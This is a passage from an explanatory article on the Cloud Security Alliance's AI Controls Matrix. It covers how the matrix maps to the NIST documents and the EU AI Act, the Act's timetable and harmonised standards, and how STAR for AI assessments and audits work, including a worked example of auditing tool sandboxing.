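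Article 15 also covers more than cybersecurity. It requires the company to state the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The evaluation results in an AICM model card would help, but they describe the model and not how well it ranks applicants.

The company must then include its evidence in the technical documentation the Act requires and complete a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. It must also sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. An AICM assessment does not replace any of these steps, although its test records could go into the documentation.

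### Whether the large gaps are "by design"

Bregkou describes the full gaps with the NIST documents as "expected and by design", explaining that these documents are guides to managing risk and leave infrastructure security to other publications such as NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. The article explains the AI Act's gaps similarly, saying that the Act deals with matters such as transparency and human oversight and "does not prescribe infrastructure security".

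This describes the documents largely correctly, since a guide to AI risk would not be expected to specify how often to rotate encryption keys, but it does not account for all of the figures. For NIST, Bregkou names data centre security, key management, business continuity and interoperability as the areas that the AICM adds. Those four domains had 51 controls in version 1.0.3. Even if every one of them has a full gap, more than half of the 110 full gaps must be in other domains. Adding human resources, endpoints and infrastructure security brings the total to 89 controls, which still leaves about 20 gaps. Bregkou does not break the 110 down by domain, so a reader has to filter the spreadsheet to see what the rest are.

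The statement about the AI Act is also too broad. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The data centre controls may help these few companies meet that legal requirement.

A gap left "by design" can still be harmful. A company that follows only the AI RMF still needs to secure its servers, whether NIST left the subject out on purpose or by oversight. The CSA also has an interest in presenting the gaps as ones that its own matrix should fill.

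The star ratings do not follow the percentages. AIUC-1 has four stars and the AI Act three, although AIUC-1 has more full gaps (104 against 85) and covers fewer controls in full or in part (143 against 162). Bregkou rates AIUC-1 higher because 97 of its 104 full gaps are left by design to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of security audit report. Bregkou makes no such allowance in rating the NIST documents and the AI Act, even though the article explains their gaps in much the same way.

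The order of the ratings does not change if all three documents are treated the same way. Without the 97 deferred controls, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the remaining 150, or 47 per cent. Excluding every full gap for the other two, the most generous treatment possible, raises the AI Act to 31 per cent and NIST to 13 per cent. The stars are best read as a rough measure of how closely each document resembles the AICM. NIST's two stars are not a criticism of its framework, and the AI Act's three stars are no reason for a company subject to the law to pay it less attention.

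The other seven full gaps are a good place to start for a company that already holds an AIUC-1 certificate. They include separating instructions from data (AIS-15), safe model file formats (MDS-13), relevant training data (DSP-24), testing the response to AI incidents (SEF-04) and the service bill of materials (STA-09).

### The AI Act's timetable

The Act applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone some of them and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

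| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market |
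| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the company with the recruitment tool has about a year before the high-risk duties apply. The retailer's shopping assistant must already make clear to shoppers that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious.

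The amendments also affect the mapping, because the CSA released version 1.1 a month before their final text appeared. Users should check any row that relies on an amended article. Article 4, for example, used to require companies to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, and now requires them to support the development of that knowledge.

### Harmonised standards and the legal standing of the AICM

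The AI Act describes many duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. These are European standards that the Commission requests from recognised standards bodies. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* explains that, until the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, it is an ordinary European standard with "no special legal status". Once it is cited, a provider that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the provider does not comply.

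One AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, has reached that stage. It sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems and chiefly supports Article 17, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that produced the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026.

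It is less certain which requirements the presumption of conformity under EN 18286 covers. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which would exclude the quality management requirements in Article 17. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes it more broadly, as covering the requirements and obligations that correspond to a standard. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 should get legal advice on this.

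The briefing lists the remaining standards as still in development, including the drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)), logging (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026)) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026)). The cybersecurity draft is the most relevant to the recruitment tool because, unlike EN 18286, it could eventually give the tool's maker a presumption of conformity with part of Article 15.

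Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act either. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. A supplier therefore cannot show that it complies with the Act by arguing that its AICM controls match ISO/IEC 42001.

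The AICM has no special standing under the Act. It is not a harmonised standard, and the CSA is not one of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). A provider that met all 247 controls would still have to prove that it complies with the Act. It can submit its AICM records as evidence, and they may be persuasive if they include real test results, but the authorities do not have to accept them as proof of compliance. A contract between companies, however, can make any of the controls binding on a supplier.

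## Assessing and auditing an AI service against the matrix

A supplier can show that it meets the AICM through STAR for AI, the CSA's assurance programme, either by answering the CSA's questionnaire itself (Level 1) or by hiring an outside auditor (Level 2). The results appear in the STAR Registry, a public list of assessed services. An early Level 2 listing may not mean that an auditor tested the AICM controls, because the first version of that level did not require it.

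### What an AI-CAIQ answer contains

Both levels use the AI-CAIQ, the matrix's questionnaire. A typical question is whether the organisation reviews its audit policies every year. The supplier answers yes or no and gives a justification and evidence in a further section, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The supplier should also explain where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins.

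Suppose the retailer reads its model supplier's answer on AIS-13, the control on sandboxing. The retailer would learn almost nothing from a bare "yes", so a useful answer would describe how the supplier isolates tools and plugins, which products the isolation covers, when somebody last tested it, and what the retailer has to do itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets an organisation answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps, provided it documents them with a remediation plan and target dates. This is reasonable, since a supplier that had to answer "no" over one small fault might be tempted to omit it. But the article does not define "minor", so suppliers may interpret it differently. Buyers who only count the "yes" answers will miss these gaps. They should look for target dates in the justifications and ask whether the supplier met those that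 have passed.

### What Valid-AI-ted can check

Self-assessments for cloud services varied widely in quality, and customers had to interpret the answers themselves, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). The CSA responded with Valid-AI-ted, which uses AI to grade a completed questionnaire. It became available for cloud services in June 2025 and for the AI-CAIQ that November.

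The supplier receives a private report with a grade for each question and domain. If the supplier passes, its public Registry listing shows a badge. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) explained in its announcement of the AI version that the badge means the answers met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

Valid-AI-ted grades suppliers' written answers and does not inspect their systems. It can identify answers that are vague or miss the point of the control. But if two suppliers submitted the same convincing description of a sandbox and only one had built it, both would probably get the same grade. Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, described collecting evidence automatically from audit logs and system settings as a future aim.

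Suppliers can also resubmit. When the cloud version started, CSA members could do so without limit and other companies up to ten times. A supplier might use the feedback to fix a weak control or only to write a better answer, and the badge looks the same either way. A buyer can ask the supplier for its private report, which has the individual grades.

### Level 2 at its launch

The CSA opened Level 2 on 20 November 2025. To qualify, an organisation needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing Valid-AI-ted score.

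None of these required an auditor to test the AICM controls. The certification auditor examined the organisation's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, and software graded the organisation's answers about the AICM. The two documents overlap, so the auditor would have seen some of the AICM safeguards, but nobody outside the organisation had to check the rest.

Companies described Level 2 differently. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, accurately reported that Microsoft paired its ISO/IEC 42001 certification with published questionnaires that had passed the CSA's quality check. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, told customers that Level 2 required a "comprehensive, independent third-party audit" of a company's AI security, governance and risk management controls. That is a fair description of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit but overstates what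 Level 2 required for the AICM. The CSA called Level 2 an "initial version" and planned to strengthen it.

### The present routes to Level 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), published on 5 March, sets rules for certification bodies, whose auditors assess organisations against the AICM as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and auditors certify organisations against both standards.

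The Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) is for certified public accountants, who carry out SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certificate, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. A "SOC 2+" report adds other criteria, in this case the AICM.

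The new routes became public in stages. Catugal (2026) reported their launch on 12 November 2026 in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*.

| Route | What the auditor examines | Who issues the result | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management and the AICM | Certification body | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management and the AICM | Certification body | The same |
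| Both standards | Security management, AI management and the AICM | Certification body | The same |
| SOC 2 | Controls over customer data and the AICM | Accountancy firm | No fixed term; the report covers one date or a past period |

Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The durations for the ISO routes are those of the underlying certificates. A Type 1 SOC 2 report describes how controls were designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of typically three to twelve months, according to RedOps Cyber Intelligence's *SOC 2 Type II*, a vendor's guide. A Type 2 report is more useful to a buyer because a company can have a control in place on the day of an audit and neglect it afterwards.

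The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now includes a route to Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001 alone. Some published advice is out of date on this point, including Colby (2026), *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, an article for the audit firm Linford & Co, which states that Level 2 requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Auditors must now submit certification audit results to the Registry themselves, which makes it harder for suppliers to misreport them. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) describes the process as submitting ISO certificates, which a supplier can hold without any AICM assessment. A careful buyer will therefore ask the certification body which AICM controls it assessed.

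Certification auditors also score how well an organisation manages its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduces a "management capability maturity model", which auditors use to score control areas and identify improvements. A buyer should ask for the scores and the scale behind them. Because the scores apply to areas, the buyer should also ask about the individual controls it depends on.

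### An example audit of AIS-13

Suppose the firm that trained the retailer's model applies for Level 2. Under AIS-13, the firm's sandboxes must keep a faulty or hijacked tool away from critical systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) divides the audit of this control into four stages. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor starts by interviewing the security architects, researchers and engineers responsible for the sandboxes and reading the firm's policies and technical documents. The engineers say that every tool runs in its own container (an isolated software environment) with no access to the internal network, but the auditor has not yet verified this independently.

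Next, the auditor establishes the population, which is every component the control applies to. The firm's inventory lists 40. The guidelines tell auditors to compare the inventory with other sources, such as deployment records, plugin directories and public announcements. The deployment records show 46 components running. Three of the six missing from the inventory are test versions of a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs written by the model. The other three are old plugins that nobody switched off.

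No sample from the inventory could have included these six components, so the auditor adds them to the list before sorting it by risk. The inventory contained ten high-risk components, and the three code interpreters bring the total to 13.

The auditor then inspects all 13 high-risk components and seven of the other 33, checking container settings, network access, time limits and the results of the firm's own attempts to break out. Eighteen of the 20 are properly isolated. The other two, both unlisted code interpreters, can reach the server that stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

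Finally, the auditor evaluates the results. The guidelines set no pass mark, and the auditor assesses whether the isolation is proportionate to each model's capabilities and risks. Although the pass rate is 90 per cent, two high-risk components expose one of the firm's most valuable assets, so the auditor would have good reason to record a failure and require a correction. The incomplete inventory is a separate problem, because audits of other controls may rely on the same list.

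### Uptake

Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2, on the day it opened. Andesite, a security company, announced on 28 January 2026 that it was the third (its press release misprints the year as 2025). A buyer who insisted on Level 2 that winter would have had very few suppliers to choose from.

When it launched STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that two other companies, Anthropic and the AI company Sierra, had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the Registry by October 2025. These certificates met only part of the requirements for Level 2.

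The published totals do not show how many suppliers use the AICM. Reavis put the Registry at more than 4,000 assessments in June 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* still listed "over 3,400" in February 2026, probably because nobody had updated it. Both figures cover the whole STAR programme, which long predates the AICM, and most of the entries probably concern ordinary cloud services.

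### Weaknesses of the audits

The result depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. The guidelines for model providers give 18 steps for AIS-13 but only two for AIS-08, which covers the security of the interfaces that other software uses to reach the model. They call for a "representative sample" but don't suggest a size. In the example, another auditor might have inspected five high-risk components and found nothing wrong.

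The CSA says auditors should adapt their procedures to current practice because AI changes quickly. A fixed test for prompt injection would soon be out of date. Certification bodies must also meet standards, including ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), which is meant to support their competence and consistency. These standards should keep out unqualified auditors, but two qualified auditors may still reach different conclusions.

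The supplier also has considerable influence over what the auditor examines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), a guide for suppliers seeking certification, treats setting the scope as part of their preparation. Some limit is unavoidable, because auditing everything a large company does would be slow and expensive. But a model provider could seek certification for its main service and leave out a cheaper one that the retailer uses. Under A&A-02, auditors check that independent assessments cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. This helps to expose omissions within a service, but it does not extend the audit to a product that the supplier left out.

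Much of the evidence, such as policies, approvals and training records, concerns the supplier's processes. Even for AIS-13, the auditor reviews the results of attack tests that the supplier may have run itself. An audit can therefore confirm that a supplier tests its model and acts on the results, even if the auditor never measures how often the model misbehaves.

The guidelines do partly address a model's behaviour. They call for regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and for auditors to verify that the supplier has re-tested a model after fixing it. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also wants its planned Catastrophic Risk Annex to focus on "what can actually be tested in production". Until the CSA finishes the annex, a buyer who cares about the model's behaviour should ask to see the actual test results.

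Commercial pressure is harder to deal with, because suppliers choose and pay their auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Code of Practice for Assessment Firms Offering STAR* (2025) gives assessment firms sales pitches and other advice to help them "upsell" STAR services. Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI* offers help at every stage, from advice on implementing controls to the full audit. A firm that did both for the same client would be judging work it had helped to shape.

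SOC 2 shows how such pressure can affect quality. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, software vendors advertise SOC 2 compliance within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accountancy firms, some of which may sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. Both sides have a commercial interest, since O'Brien's firm sells audits.

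The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has tightened its peer reviews, in which accountants check other firms' work. Reviewers who see signs of risk may compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and tests do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. These complaints are about SOC 2 in general, and the reviews do not cover the ISO routes.

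### Checking a Registry listing

A Registry listing can combine several assessments of different ages and kinds.

| Part of the listing | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|
| Programme | Whether the entry belongs to STAR for AI, which uses the AICM, or to the older STAR programme, which uses the CCM |
| Level | Whether it is a self-assessment, a self-assessment with a Valid-AI-ted badge, or Level 2 |
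| Basis of Level 2 | Which certificate or report supports it, and whether an auditor assessed the AICM controls |
| Questionnaire version | Whether the supplier answered version 1.1 or an earlier one |
| Dates | When the supplier last renewed the AI-CAIQ, and when the certificate expires |
| Service | Whether the entry covers the product the buyer will use |
| Other certificates | Who issued them, since the CSA displays some that it does not run, such as AIUC-1 |

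The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* shows why the details of a registry entry matter. In August 2026, the most recent date on the listing was 30 June 2026, but that was the date of the cloud questionnaire. The AI-CAIQ, version 1.0.2, was dated 18 November 2025. The general description of Level 2 mentioned both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but the entry itself listed a Valid-AI-ted questionnaire and ISO/IEC 42001 as its basis, so Zendesk had qualified under the original rules.

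Similar names can also cause confusion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Andesite* shows a "STAR Certification" for the CCM under third-party audits and the AI-CAIQ under self-assessments. The listing was last updated six days before Andesite announced its AI certification.

Buyers should read the questionnaire as well as the listing, and ask the supplier for the certificate's scope and the auditor's findings. SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified parties, so a buyer will usually have to request one.
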